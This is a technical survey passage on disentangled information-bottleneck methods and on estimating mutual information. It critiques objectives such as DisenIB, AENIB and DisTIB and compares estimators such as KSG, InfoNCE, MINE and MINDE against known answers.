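VIB and CEB penalize nuisance information, which pushes the encoder to discard it. Other methods keep it in a separate code. Their encoder produces a task code Z, which predicts the label, and a nuisance code Zn for everything else. A decoder is trained to reconstruct the input from these codes. For handwritten digits, Z should record which digit it is, and Zn the slant, thickness and position. Keeping the nuisance information lets researchers inspect it, combine it with other labels to make new images, or check whether an input has nuisances unlike those in training.

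### The disentangled information bottleneck

Pan, Niu and colleagues (2020), in *Disentangled Information Bottleneck*, proposed an objective called DisenIB, which maximises

I(Z;Y) + I(X;Zn,Y) − I(Zn;Z)

The term I(Z;Y) rewards the task code Z for predicting the label, and the usual cross-entropy bounds it. I(X;Zn,Y) rewards the nuisance code Zn for encoding information about the image that the label lacks. In practice, a decoder reconstructs the image from Zn and the true label, and a smaller reconstruction error gives a higher bound on this term. Because the decoder already receives the label, Zn does not need to encode it. The objective penalizes overlap between the two codes through I(Zn;Z) and has no β to tune.

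If each input has a single label, the optimum leaves no residual information in Z. At the optimum, Z determines the label, Zn and the label together determine the input, and Zn is independent of Z. Because Z determines the label, Zn is also independent of the pair (Z, Y), so Zn and Z remain independent given the label. Since Zn determines the input once the label is known, Z provides no further information about the input, and I(X;Z|Y) = 0. The decomposition X = f(Y, N) guarantees that such a pair of codes exists, with N as the nuisance code.

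Pan and colleagues motivate DisenIB with a theorem that raising β in the ordinary bottleneck always strictly reduces I(Z;Y) if Z contains any information. The two-bit example contradicts the theorem, since the label bit is the best code there for every β strictly between 0 and 1. They are still right that trained approximations lose label information in practice. MNIST labels have an entropy of 2.30 nats. When Pan and colleagues tuned VIB until its code contained 2.30 nats about the input, only 1.99 nats were about the label on test images. DisenIB reached 2.17 nats in a single training run.

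### Later designs

Jeong, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Multiple Reliability Measures via Nuisance-extended Information Bottleneck*, developed AENIB, an autoencoder-based method whose objective is

I(Z;Y) − β I(X;Z) − I(Zn;Y) + α I(X;Z,Zn)

Here the decoder receives the task code instead of the true label, and the objective directly penalizes any label information in Zn. Jeong and colleagues want Z to encode every signal in the image that correlates with the label, so that some survive when a corruption destroys others. They object that DisenIB can reach its optimum when Z encodes only a few shortcuts.

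AENIB's objective, when computed exactly, also cannot favour a code that captures more of the signals that identify the class. Suppose that shape and colour each identify the class in every training image. A code that reads only the colour then has the same mutual information with every other variable as a code that reads both, so no combination of the objective's terms can give the code that reads both a better score. If AENIB does learn more of the signals, the cause must be the training process, in which the reconstruction error also sends gradients into the task encoder.

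Their supporting lemma also has a gap. It is about a corrupted image that has kept its label information. According to the lemma, if the two codes reconstruct that image, and Zn is independent of the label and independent of Z, then Z has all the label information. In the two-bit example, where the label is A, let Z be B and let Zn record whether A and B differ. All three assumptions hold, yet Z has no information about the label. The lemma needs the stronger assumption that Zn is independent of Z and the label jointly. The classification loss would rule out this case on clean images, but the lemma is about corrupted images, which AENIB doesn't train on.

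Dang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangled Representation Learning with Transmitted Information Bottleneck*, wanted to avoid adversarial training, which they consider unstable and slow. Their method, DisTIB, maximises

I(Z;Y) + I(X;Z,Zn) − β [I(X;Z) + I(X;Zn)]

and every term has a variational bound of the kind VIB uses. Nothing here mentions overlap between the codes, but the charge is hidden in the bracket. If the two encoders add their noise independently, the chain rule gives

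I(X;Z) + I(X;Zn) = I(X;Z,Zn) + I(Z;Zn)

so paying for each code separately means paying twice for anything that appears in both.

However, the objective doesn't determine which code holds the nuisance information. Dang and colleagues prove that the optimal Z is minimal, but only by assuming that I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y), which for a sufficient code is equivalent to minimality. On MNIST, their estimate of I(X;Z) settled near the entropy of the labels, so something in the approximation or the training must have favoured the intended split.

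The scores below show the differences in the two-bit example, where X = (A, B) and Y = A. They are in bits, with α = 1 and β = 0.1, and higher is better.

| Task code Z | Nuisance code Zn | DisenIB | AENIB | DisTIB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 3 | 2.9 | 2.8 |
| A | Whether A and B differ | 3 | 2.9 | 2.8 |
| Both bits | A constant | 2 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Both bits | B | 2 | 2.8 | 2.7 |
| A | Both bits | 2 | 1.9 | 2.7 |

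DisenIB penalizes each of the last three splits by one bit. DisTIB gives the same score to the intended split and to one that puts everything in Z. AENIB separates those two only through β, which Jeong and colleagues usually set to 0.0001. They found that the results were sensitive to β. With β at zero, the network put most of the information in Z, and raising β moved more of the image's recognisable content into Zn.

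AdverISF, the method in *Refining the Information Bottleneck via Adversarial Information Separation*, treats the second code in the opposite way from AENIB. It trains this "noise" code to help predict the target. An encoder trained only to make the noise code independent of Z could output random numbers unrelated to the input, which would be perfectly independent but would put no pressure on Z to become cleaner. AdverISF therefore gives both codes to a second predictor, so that the noise code learns to supply the information about the target that Z has missed.

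According to the paper's analysis, the first noise code retains task information, so it is not a nuisance in the sense used here. AdverISF feeds this code into a second pair of encoders, which extract another task code, and combines the task codes for the final prediction.

The evidence for AdverISF is its accuracy on small datasets. With 30 training examples of concrete strength, its better version explained 53% of the variance in test results, compared with 27% for VIB. With 500 examples, VIB did better, explaining 88% compared with AdverISF's 83%. On a cement design task, AdverISF explained 90% and VIB 62%, but the test set had only nine experiments. Removing AdverISF's second stage reduced accuracy the most, while removing the adversary mainly made results more variable when there was little training data.

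### Making two codes independent

DisenIB must minimise I(Zn;Z), the total correlation between the nuisance and task codes when each is treated as a block. Neither the joint distribution of the codes nor the product of their marginals has a usable formula, but both are easy to sample. The two codes from one image are a draw from the joint distribution. Shuffling the nuisance codes within a batch, so that each task code is paired with one from another image, gives approximate draws from the product.

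A classifier, or discriminator, then learns to distinguish real pairs from shuffled ones. If it trains on equal numbers of both and assigns a pair probability d of being real, log(d/(1 − d)) estimates the log of the ratio between the two distributions, and the average over real pairs estimates I(Zn;Z). A pair with d = 0.8 contributes ln 4, or 1.39 nats. Training alternates between updating the discriminator and updating the encoders to make real pairs resemble shuffled ones. *Flexibly Fair Representation Learning by Disentanglement* (2019) applies the same procedure to more than two blocks to separate sensitive attributes from the rest of a code. The encoders train only against the current discriminator, so if it is weak, some dependence can remain.

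AdverISF replaces the discriminator's probability with an estimate of the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far probability mass must move to turn the real pairs into the shuffled ones. This distance still gives a useful gradient when the two sets of pairs are easy to tell apart. Unlike mutual information, it falls when the codes merely shrink, so the method also relies on its compression penalties to maintain the codes' scale. Performance held up with an adversary weight of up to 1 but collapsed at 10, where the encoders discarded predictive information to make the codes independent.

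AENIB's discriminator compares the pair (Z, Zn) with draws from a standard normal. This is a stronger constraint than independence between the two codes, because it also pushes all the coordinates to be independent and normally distributed. It may be too strong. When Jeong and colleagues dropped this loss, the error on corrupted CIFAR-10 images fell slightly, from 23.3% to 22.4%, although the images the decoder generated became much worse. Dropping the penalty on label information in Zn raised the error to 24.1%. They conclude that, for robustness, Zn's independence from the label matters more than its independence from Z. Both differences are under one percentage point, so they are at most weak evidence for this conclusion.

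### Disentangling without labels

The shuffling technique comes from work on the other sense of disentanglement, with one factor per coordinate, where nobody supplies labels. The starting point is the variational autoencoder (VAE), which encodes an image as a noisy code and decodes it again. β-VAE, which Higgins and colleagues introduced in 2016, maximises

E[log p(x|z)] − β KL(p(z|x)‖r(z))

averaged over images. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second is VIB's compression penalty. An ordinary VAE has β = 1, and β-VAE uses larger values. In the supervised objective a β above 1 would make the code collapse, and it would here too if the decoder were flexible enough to model the images by itself. The usual decoders are too simple for that, so they still need the code.

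When the reference r(z) has independent coordinates, the average penalty splits into three parts:

I(X;Z) + TC(Z) + Σ KL(p(z_j)‖r(z_j))

TC(Z) is the total correlation, and the last term measures how far each coordinate's distribution is from its reference. Raising β therefore pushes the coordinates towards independence but also removes information about the image, which worsens reconstructions. Kim and Mnih (2018), in *Disentangling by Factorising*, argued that the extra penalty on I(X;Z) might be neither necessary nor desirable. Their FactorVAE keeps the ordinary VAE objective and adds a penalty on the total correlation, estimated using a discriminator and samples of Z whose coordinates have been shuffled separately.

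Total correlation has a closed form for Gaussian codes, equal to half the difference between the log of the product of the variances and the log of the covariance matrix's determinant. *Revisiting Factorizing Aggregated Posterior in Learning Disentangled Representations* (2020) uses this formula to check estimates of total correlation. Two coordinates with unit variance have a total correlation of 0.83 nats if their correlation is 0.9, and zero if they are uncorrelated.

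As the two-bit example showed, independent coordinates need not match the intended factors. Locatello and colleagues (2018) proved that this problem is general in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. For example, suppose slant and thickness are independent standard normal variables, and we replace them with their sum and difference, each divided by √2. The new variables are also independent standard normals, so their total correlation is zero, but changing the slant alone changes both of them.

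By the theorem, any two or more independent factors with a density have infinitely many one-to-one transformations that leave their joint distribution unchanged while making every new coordinate depend on every old one. One such transformation recodes each factor as a standard normal, rotates the result, and reverses the recoding. A generator that uses the original factors and one that uses the transformed factors then produce the same distribution of images. A code that is disentangled for one generator is entangled for the other, and no one can tell from unlabelled images which generator is the true one.

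In *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), Locatello and colleagues point out that the theorem holds even with infinitely many images. It still leaves room for assumptions, because it covers arbitrary generators, and real images may have structure that a suitable network happens to favour. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) therefore asks researchers to state which assumptions about the model and the data their results depend on.

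### What task labels settle

Task labels partly get around the theorem. If each input has one label, a sufficient and minimal Z must be equivalent to the label, so its content is no longer ambiguous. This is enough to separate task from nuisance in the sense used here.

The nuisance code is much less constrained. For example, Zn could measure how far a digit leans left if it is a 3 and how far right if it is an 8. If both digits lean equally often in each direction, this code is independent of the label, and together with the label it reconstructs the image perfectly. DisenIB's objective scores it as highly as a code that measures slant the same way for every digit. The second row of the table above shows a two-bit version of this example.

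*Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees* (2019) formalizes the distinction. A code is consistent with a factor if the factor stays fixed whenever the code does, even when other codes change. It is restrictive if changing the code changes only that factor. When the learned model matches the data, labels for one factor guarantee consistency, but restrictiveness requires more supervision, such as labels for the remaining factors or pairs of examples that share them. In the slant example, changing the digit while holding Zn fixed also reverses the slant, so the task code is consistent but not restrictive.

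As with speech, the choice of label decides what counts as nuisance. On Sprites, a set of cartoon game characters, Pan and colleagues used body colour as the label, so hair belonged in the nuisance code, while Dang and colleagues included hair in the label, so it belonged in the task code. The labels also have to be correct. Dang and colleagues list label noise as a limitation of DisTIB, and *Is the Information Bottleneck Robust Enough?* (2025) addresses that problem with two codes, one for clean labels and one for label noise.

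### Testing the separation

The commonest numerical test trains a new classifier to predict the label from each code. It should do well from Z and no better than chance from Zn. Pan and colleagues ran it on MNIST for DisenIB and two earlier separation methods, and also estimated how much each task code contained about the input. These are the results on the training images:

| Method | Accuracy from Zn | Accuracy from Z | I(X;Z), nats |
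|---|---|---|---|
| Mathieu and colleagues' method (2016) | 10.0% | 99.2% | 7.92 |
| Hadad and colleagues' method (2018) | 10.1% | 99.7% | 9.86 |
| DisenIB | 10.0% | 99.6% | 2.32 |

All three pass the label test, but their task codes carry very different amounts of information about the image. Picking out one of MNIST's 60,000 training images takes 11 nats, so a task code with 9.86 nats has nearly enough to identify the individual image. The label test misses this because it measures only task information in the nuisance code. The label accounts for only 2.30 nats, so a much larger I(X;Z) shows that the task code also contains nuisance information.

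Dang and colleagues repeated the comparison with their own method, DisTIB, and found the same pattern, except that DisenIB's task code now leaked too. In both papers, the researchers compared their own new method with older ones, and theirs did best. The results also depend on mutual-information estimators, which can have large errors.

If the nuisances are known, one can directly measure how much information the code retains about them. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) did this for concept bottleneck models, which first predict human-named concepts, such as an object's colour, and then predict the label from those. It estimated how much information the code contains about each nuisance beyond what the concepts explain. Ordinary concept bottleneck models did not consistently remove nuisance information, and two popular variants often kept more of it than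 models with no concept layer. Adding an information bottleneck term reduced nuisance information the most. This measurement covers only the listed nuisances, whereas the residual information also limits how much the code can retain about unlisted ones.

A swap test takes Z from one image and Zn from another, decodes the combination, and checks by eye whether the result has the class of the first and the style of the second. DisenIB and DisTIB both produced convincing grids of swapped images on MNIST, Sprites and dSprites, a set of plain shapes in varying positions and rotations. A good grid shows more than the objectives guarantee. The leaning-digit code satisfies them but would fail the test, because a style taken from a left-leaning 3 would produce a right-leaning 8. Success on these simple images is therefore partly due to the networks' tendency to learn simple codes.

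Jeong and colleagues trained DisenIB on CIFAR-10 photographs and swapped the nuisance codes, Zn, of different images. They report that Zn often contained highly semantic content and that swapping it could change the reconstruction completely. Reconstructions from their own competing method, AENIB, kept the original content better. They judged this from example pictures and did not count how often it happened. Still, the result shows that chance-level label prediction from Zn on MNIST is poor evidence about harder images.

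The nuisance code can itself be useful. Jeong and colleagues scored how typical an input's Zn was and added this to a score based on the classifier's output, to help a CIFAR-10 model flag images from other datasets. They measured AUROC, the probability that a random unfamiliar image gets a higher novelty score than a random familiar one. AUROC rose from 0.90 to 0.98 for photographs of house numbers but stayed at 0.86 for CIFAR-100, whose images resemble CIFAR-10's. Dang and colleagues combined task codes with various nuisance codes to generate extra training examples. With five classes and one labelled image per class, accuracy rose from 69% to 77%, although that version of the method also corrected its class averages in another way.

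Pan and colleagues also cited DisenIB's ability to detect unfamiliar inputs as evidence for the method. Using their code, Jeong and colleagues reproduced the result for random noise shown to an MNIST model, with an AUROC of 0.997 for DisenIB and 0.988 for VIB. DisenIB had no consistent advantage in classifying corrupted images. On MNIST-C, a corrupted version of MNIST, its average error was 35.2%, compared with 37.6% for VIB and 34.5% for an ordinary classifier. On CIFAR-10-C, a corrupted version of CIFAR-10, DisenIB and VIB both averaged 15.2%. AENIB had lower error than either method on both datasets.

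## Estimating mutual information, and tests against known answers

The comparison of task codes on MNIST relied on values such as I(X;Z) = 9.86 nats. Researchers must estimate these values from a sample because the true distribution of images is unknown. Below, X and Y are any two variables, such as an input and its code, or a task code and a nuisance code, and N is the number of sampled pairs.

We judge an estimator by running it on data whose mutual information is known. For two Gaussian variables with correlation ρ, the mutual information is −½ log(1 − ρ²) nats, or 0.83 nats at a correlation of 0.9. Let X be 20 independent Gaussian numbers, and let each number in Y have a correlation of 0.9 with its counterpart in X. The information adds up over the 20 pairs, so I(X;Y) is 16.6 nats.

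When the data are known to be Gaussian, measuring the 20 correlations on only 128 samples and putting them into the formula estimates the mutual information with a typical error of about 0.4 nats. General-purpose estimators cannot assume a Gaussian distribution, and most fail on this example.

### Nearest neighbours

The simplest method sorts the data into bins and applies the definition of mutual information to the counts. With ten bins per coordinate, the example's 40 coordinates give 10^40 bins, nearly all of them empty. *Estimating Mutual Information* (Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger, 2004) instead uses distances between data points, in a method now called KSG after their initials.

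For each sampled pair, KSG finds the kth nearest neighbour, taking the distance between two pairs to be the larger of their distance in X and their distance in Y. It then counts the points that lie closer than this in X alone, n_x, and in Y alone, n_y. The estimate is

ψ(k) + ψ(N) − average of [ψ(n_x + 1) + ψ(n_y + 1)]

where ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the natural logarithm for large numbers. If X and Y depend strongly on each other, points that are close in X are close in Y too. Few points are then close in only one of them, the counts are small and the estimate is high. With k = 1 and 100 samples, a point with n_x = 5 and n_y = 3 contributes 1.06 nats to the average.

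The KSG formula comes from writing mutual information as H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y). One can estimate each entropy from distances to neighbours by assuming the density is constant around each point. The resulting error depends on the size of the neighbourhood, so KSG uses the same distance for all three entropies to cancel most of it. In simulations, Kraskov and colleagues found the average estimate was zero for independent variables, but they could not prove that this always holds.

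In high dimensions even the nearest neighbour is far away, and the density is no longer roughly constant over that distance. The estimate also cannot exceed ψ(N) − ψ(k + 1), which is less than log N, because each point's k neighbours themselves count towards n_x or n_y. In the example, KSG would need more than 16 million samples before it could return the right answer.

### Critics and lower bounds

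Neural estimators train a critic, a network f(x,y) that learns to score true pairs above shuffled ones. DisenIB's discriminator is one example. The best-known estimators use an inequality that Donsker and Varadhan published in 1983:

I(X;Y) ≥ E_true[f] − log E_shuffled[e^f]

The first average is over true pairs and the second over shuffled pairs. Reweighting the distribution of shuffled pairs by e^f and rescaling it to sum to one gives a new distribution. The inequality holds because its two sides differ by exactly the KL divergence from the true joint distribution to this new one, and KL divergence is never negative. The two sides are equal when f is the log of p(x,y)/(p(x)p(y)), plus any constant. MINE, which Belghazi and colleagues introduced in 2018, trains a network to maximise the right-hand side.

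The inequality holds for exact averages, but MINE estimates them from samples. Poole, Ozair and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* that the resulting estimate is neither a lower nor an upper bound on mutual information. The log of a sample average is, on average, lower than the log of the true average, and MINE subtracts this log, which pushes the estimate up.

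The NWJ bound, named after Nguyen, Wainwright and Jordan, avoids this by replacing the logarithm with a straight line that lies above it, log u ≤ u/e:

I(X;Y) ≥ E_true[f] − E_shuffled[e^f]/e

Sample averages now estimate the right-hand side without bias, but the critic has to get its overall scale right, because the bound is tight only when the critic equals 1 plus the log of the ratio. *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (2025) gives a family of bounds that loosens steadily from Donsker and Varadhan's inequality to NWJ, so NWJ is never tighter for the same critic.

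InfoNCE, which van den Oord and colleagues introduced in 2018, works on a batch of K true pairs. The critic scores each x against all K values of y in the batch:

I(X;Y) ≥ E[(1/K) Σ_i log( e^f(x_i,y_i) / ((1/K) Σ_j e^f(x_i,y_j)) )]

The InfoNCE bound uses a classification task in which the critic is given one x and K candidates and must pick the candidate that belongs with x. The bound equals log K minus the cross-entropy of the critic's predictions. Poole and colleagues first proved that it is a lower bound on mutual information, since the original derivation relied on an approximation.

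### The log N barrier

Cross-entropy cannot be negative, so InfoNCE cannot exceed log K, which is 4.9 nats for a batch of 128. In the Gaussian example, a good critic picks the right partner nearly every time, and the estimate would be almost the same if the variables had 1,000 nats of mutual information. To reach 16.6 nats, InfoNCE needs a batch of at least e^16.6 (about 16 million) pairs, and the critic must score every x in the batch against every y.

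NWJ has no such cap, but its variance is enormous. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) proves that, even with the best possible critic, the variance is at least

(e^I − 1)/N

where I is the true mutual information. Getting the standard deviation down to 1 nat in the example takes at least 16 million samples. The trouble comes from the average over shuffled pairs. Nearly all of that average comes from shuffled pairs that happen to look like true ones, and these turn up roughly once in 16 million. A typical batch contains none, so the estimate is 1 nat too high. If one does turn up in a batch of 128, the estimate for that batch falls by more than 100,000 nats.

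Poole and colleagues also combined InfoNCE and NWJ into one estimator with a parameter α between 0 and 1. It equals InfoNCE at α = 1 and NWJ at α = 0, and it cannot exceed log(K/α). With α = 0.01 and a batch size of K = 128, the estimate can reach 9.5 nats, but its variance is higher.

McAllester and Stratos (2020), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, proved that the difficulty goes beyond these particular formulas. Take any method that turns N samples into a number, and suppose that for every possible distribution the number is below the true mutual information at least 99% of the time. Then for any distribution, and any N of at least 50, the number is at most

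2 log N + 5

nats with a probability of at least 96%. Such a method is called a distribution-free, high-confidence lower bound, and the theorem says that it cannot grow faster than order log N.

Suppose X has a vast number of possible values. The proof constructs a second distribution that keeps the most common values, up to a fixed multiple of N², and spreads the remaining probability evenly over the same number of rare ones. A sample of size N will almost never contain a rare value twice, so it has the same pattern of repeats under both distributions. But the second distribution has so few values that its entropy is at most about 2 log N plus a constant, and mutual information cannot exceed entropy. A method that must be correct for the second distribution has to give a low estimate for it, and since the method cannot distinguish the two, it gives a low estimate for the original too.

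With 128 samples the limit is 14.7 nats, so no method can guarantee the example's 16.6. With 1,000 samples the limit rises to 18.8, so the theorem no longer rules out that guarantee. The limit matters more when the mutual information is larger. MNIST's 60,000 training images allow a guarantee of at most 27 nats, and doubling the dataset adds only 1.4. Guaranteeing 100 nats would take about 4 × 10^20 samples. The result also contradicts a theorem in the paper on MINE that a manageable number of samples is enough. McAllester and Stratos found an error in that theorem's proof.

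The theorem limits what an estimator can guarantee, but an estimator with no guarantee can still be accurate. McAllester and Stratos suggest fitting one probability model to X and another to X given Y, then subtracting the second cross-entropy from the first. Each cross-entropy is an upper bound on an entropy, so their difference is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the mutual information. They tested the method on 128-dimensional Gaussian variables with batches of 128. When the true value was 18.4 nats, InfoNCE returned 4.8, NWJ 9.3, MINE 9.4 and the difference of entropies 18.4. When it was 106 nats, InfoNCE returned 4.9, NWJ 50, MINE 35 and the difference of entropies 104.

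The comparison shows every method at its best, because McAllester and Stratos chose each one's settings by how close the result came to the known answer. Their own method also used distributions of roughly the right shape, Gaussian in one version and logistic, which looks similar, in the other. On real text, where they used language models, their method gave 55 bits for pairs of translated sentences and −2.6 bits for shuffled pairs. The true value for shuffled pairs is zero, so the −2.6 bits gives a rough idea of the error when there is no mutual information.

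### What to minimise

A bottleneck should reduce I(X;Z), and a lower bound is unsuitable for this. If a designer penalises the InfoNCE estimate of I(X;Z) with a batch of 128, a code with 11 nats and a code with 8 both score about 4.9, so the encoder gains almost nothing by moving from the first to the second. The encoder can also lower the penalty by making the code harder for the critic to decode. Scrambling the code in a fixed way that the critic cannot learn to undo reduces the estimate to zero without removing any information.

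Maximising a lower bound does not have this problem, because the encoder and the critic are both trained to raise the bound, and it can be high only if the mutual information is high. When the goal is to minimise mutual information, the safe choice is to minimise an upper bound, which cannot be low unless the mutual information is also low.

Upper bounds need more knowledge than lower ones. Poole and colleagues note that they become practical when the conditional distribution of one variable given the other has a formula. A bottleneck's noisy encoder meets this condition, and VIB's penalty is one such bound. Another needs no reference distribution. It compares the probability of each code under its own input with the average over the other inputs in the batch:

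I(X;Z) ≤ E[log( p(z_i|x_i) / ((1/(K−1)) Σ_{j≠i} p(z_i|x_j)) )]

If the average includes the code's own input, the result is the lower bound Fischer warned about. Leaving that input out gives an upper bound. The true value lies between the two, although the lower bound still cannot exceed log K.

CLUB, which Cheng and colleagues introduced in 2020, is a simpler upper bound:

I(X;Y) ≤ E_true[log p(y|x)] − E_shuffled[log p(y|x)]

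CLUB is an upper bound because an average of logs is never more than the log of the average. For the same reason, it is looser than the bound above, which averages the probabilities before taking the log. The two agree only in special cases, such as a batch of two. For a Gaussian pair with correlation ρ, CLUB equals ρ²/(1 − ρ²), which is 4.3 nats at a correlation of 0.9, against a true value of 0.83. On the 20-pair example, it gives 85 nats instead of 16.6.

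The CLUB formula requires p(y|x). When that is unknown, users train a network q(y|x) to approximate it, and the estimate is no longer guaranteed to be an upper bound. If q ignores x, for example, the two averages in the formula are equal and the estimate is zero, however much information X and Y share. This matters for methods that split a representation into two codes and minimise the mutual information between them, I(Zn;Z), because the distribution of one code given the other usually has no formula. Designers must then use either a critic or a learned q, and neither can prove that the codes share no information.

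### Estimating with a diffusion model

MINDE, which Franzese and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses a diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators. Such a model learns to remove noise. Its output at each noise level is the score, the direction in which a noisy sample becomes more probable. MINDE adds gradually more noise to X and learns two scores, one that uses Y and one that does not. If Y contains information about X, knowing it changes the best way to remove the noise. The estimate adds up the squared difference between the scores over all noise levels t:

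I(X;Y) ≈ ½ ∫ g(t)² E‖s(x_t, t, y) − s(x_t, t)‖² dt

Here x_t is the noisy version of X, and g(t) sets how quickly the noise grows. With perfect scores the formula is nearly exact. It has no log N cap because it contains no batch average of exponentials. But it is not a bound, and errors in the scores add to the squared difference even when Y is irrelevant. This version is called MINDE-C. Another version, MINDE-J, models X and Y jointly.

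### The 2026 benchmark

Foresti, Franzese and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation*, compared KSG, a second nearest-neighbour method, MINE, NWJ, InfoNCE and both versions of MINDE. The team includes the main developers of MINDE. One group of tests started from a known dependence between X and Y, then transformed each variable separately with either simple formulas or trained networks. These transformations were one-to-one, so they left the true mutual information unchanged. The other group used real images and controlled only how they were paired.

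The table gives some results from the synthetic tests, in nats. Each is an average over ten runs with 100,000 training samples. X and Y have the same number of dimensions, and each dimension adds 2 nats.

| Data | True value | KSG | MINE | NWJ | InfoNCE | MINDE-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, 1 dimension | 2 | 2.00 | 1.98 | 1.97 | 1.80 | 1.97 |
| Gaussian, 4 dimensions | 8 | 7.38 | 6.66 | 5.71 | 5.95 | 7.81 |
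| Gaussian, 8 dimensions | 16 | 8.93 | 9.74 | 6.13 | 6.24 | 15.66 |
| Gaussian, 64 dimensions | 128 | 4.95 | 9.51 | 5.84 | 6.24 | 99.58 |
| Uniform, 64 dimensions | 128 | 4.50 | 9.21 | 5.87 | 6.24 | 50.08 |

InfoNCE stops at 6.24 nats, the log of 512. The third row has about as much total information as the 20-pair example, and only MINDE comes near the true value there. The last two rows have exactly the same dependence, since the uniform variables are the Gaussian ones with each coordinate recoded. This recoding doesn't change the mutual information, but MINDE's estimate halves for the uniform variables. Foresti and colleagues attribute this to the sharp edges of the uniform distribution, where the score changes abruptly and is hard to learn.

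MINDE's advantage also depends on plentiful data. For four-dimensional Gaussian variables that share 8 nats, it estimated 360 nats from 100 samples, 29 from 1,000 and 8.1 from 10,000. KSG's estimates rose from 3.4 to 6.6 nats over the same range, so its error was much smaller at 100 samples. On simple low-dimensional data, KSG often matched or beat the neural methods with much less computation. Foresti and colleagues conclude that no estimator is best in every setting.

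The image tests used pairs of images from the same class. If an image determines its class, and the paired images have nothing else in common, their mutual information is the entropy of the class, which is 2.3 nats for ten equally common classes. On raw MNIST images, the errors at this value were 0.40 nats for MINE, 0.51 for MINDE-C and 1.36 for NWJ. KSG and InfoNCE did not finish within the time limit. In a harder version, the paired images were related through their brightness and had 5 nats of mutual information. The errors there were 2.3 nats for MINE, 0.9 for MINDE-C and 3.5 for NWJ.

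In the same class-pairing test on CIFAR-10, MINE, NWJ and InfoNCE had errors of at most 0.03 nats once a network had compressed each photograph to 16 numbers, and KSG's error was even smaller. With 512 numbers per photograph, the three critic-based methods still had errors of at most 0.05 nats, but both versions of MINDE failed numerically. Foresti and colleagues recommend compressing data before estimating, even for neural methods.

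That advice goes somewhat beyond the evidence. The detailed results use raw images from MNIST but compressed images from CIFAR-10. Foresti and colleagues say that the critic-based methods also failed completely on raw CIFAR-10 photographs, but they give no figures. The compressed test is also easy, because the paired photographs share only their class and the compressing network keeps the classes distinct. Compression can lose mutual information but can't add it, so if a network dropped what the photographs share, even an accurate estimator would give too low a figure for the original photographs.

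### Instability and variance

Every estimator in the benchmark levelled off at high mutual information in low dimensions, even on Gaussian data. Foresti and colleagues trace part of this to rounding. For one Gaussian pair, a small error in the correlation ρ is multiplied by ρ/(1 − ρ²) in the mutual information I, a factor that grows roughly as e^(2I). At a correlation of 0.999999, the pair shares 6.56 nats. An error of one in a million, about the precision of the standard number format for neural networks, shifts that value by about half a nat. The 20-pair example avoids this because its information is spread over many moderate correlations, and the factor is only 4.7 for each.

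Sharp dependence causes another problem for MINDE. Its model is trained only on data with some noise added, and even a little noise destroys most of the information in a nearly perfect correlation. Lowering the minimum noise level recovers more of that information but requires more training data.

The data are another source of error, because mutual information is the average of log p(x,y)/(p(x)p(y)) over true pairs, and this log ratio can vary greatly from pair to pair. For example, a channel might fail half the time and send a fixed symbol, and otherwise deliver one of e^20 equally likely messages. A failure contributes 0.7 nats and a success 20.7, so the mutual information is 10.7 nats and the log ratio has a standard deviation of 10. Even with the exact ratio, an estimate from 100 samples would have a standard error of 1 nat. In the benchmark's version of this test, the problem was bias,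 because the estimators failed to learn the rare cases. At a true value of 10 nats, errors ranged from 3.6 to 6.9 nats.

Foresti and colleagues also argue that no estimator can exceed log N unless it makes assumptions about the distribution. With 100,000 samples, log N is 11.5 nats, and MINDE returned about 100 nats, so by their argument it must rely on such an assumption. Their error analysis requires scores that change smoothly and information spread thinly over many dimensions, which suggests that this is the assumption. The synthetic tests suit it well because they were built by stacking independent copies of a small problem.

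### A protocol for small samples

Most experimenters have no more samples (N) than dimensions. Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman (2025), in *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data*, argue that estimation can still work in this case if X and Y depend on each other through only a few hidden variables. The number of samples needed then depends on the number of hidden variables rather than the number of dimensions.

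Their protocol starts with InfoNCE and a critic that encodes X and Y separately into short vectors, then takes their dot product. During training, the estimate on the training data rises without limit or up to the estimator's cap, while the estimate on held-out data rises and then collapses. They stop training when the held-out estimate peaks, but report the training estimate from that point because the held-out one tends to be too low. They add dimensions to the critic's vectors until the estimate stops rising.

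They then repeat the procedure on halves of the data, thirds, and so on down to tenths. If the estimate changes in a straight line as the pieces get smaller, they extend the line to an infinite sample size and report the result with an error bar. If the trend is curved, they report failure.

The main test passed ten hidden Gaussian variables through random networks to make 500-dimensional data with a true mutual information of 4 bits. The protocol estimated 4.1 ± 0.2 bits from 256 samples. This does not break the log N barrier, since log₂ 256 is 8 bits. KSG gave between 1 and 2.8 bits, depending on its settings and the sample size. MINDE failed on the small sample, and its two versions gave 131 and 412 bits with 16,384 samples.

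With 100 hidden variables, the estimates recovered only part of the information, even from about 100,000 samples. With 500 hidden variables, equal to the number of measurements, the estimates stayed far below the true value. Abdelaleem and colleagues calculate that, for Gaussian variables, the number of samples needed even to detect a weak dependence grows with the square of the number of hidden variables.

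When the true mutual information was 8 bits, the usual critics failed. InfoNCE reached its upper limit, and SMILE, a version of MINE that clips the critic's scores, greatly overestimated it on large samples. Abdelaleem and colleagues fixed SMILE with an information bottleneck, giving the critic noisy encoders with a small VIB-style penalty on each. This stopped the critic from memorising individual samples, and the estimates stayed close to 8 bits.

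The protocol's error bars can be too narrow. With 16,384 samples of the 4-bit data, it estimated 3.7 ± 0.1 bits, which excludes the true value. On a dataset with spiral-shaped dependence, it estimated 0.69 ± 0.04 nats when the true value was 1.02, and the result still passed the straight-line check. A wider critic raised the estimate to 0.99 ± 0.05. The check can detect a shortage of data, but it can miss a critic that is too simple for the problem, because such a critic can give the same wrong answer at every sample size.

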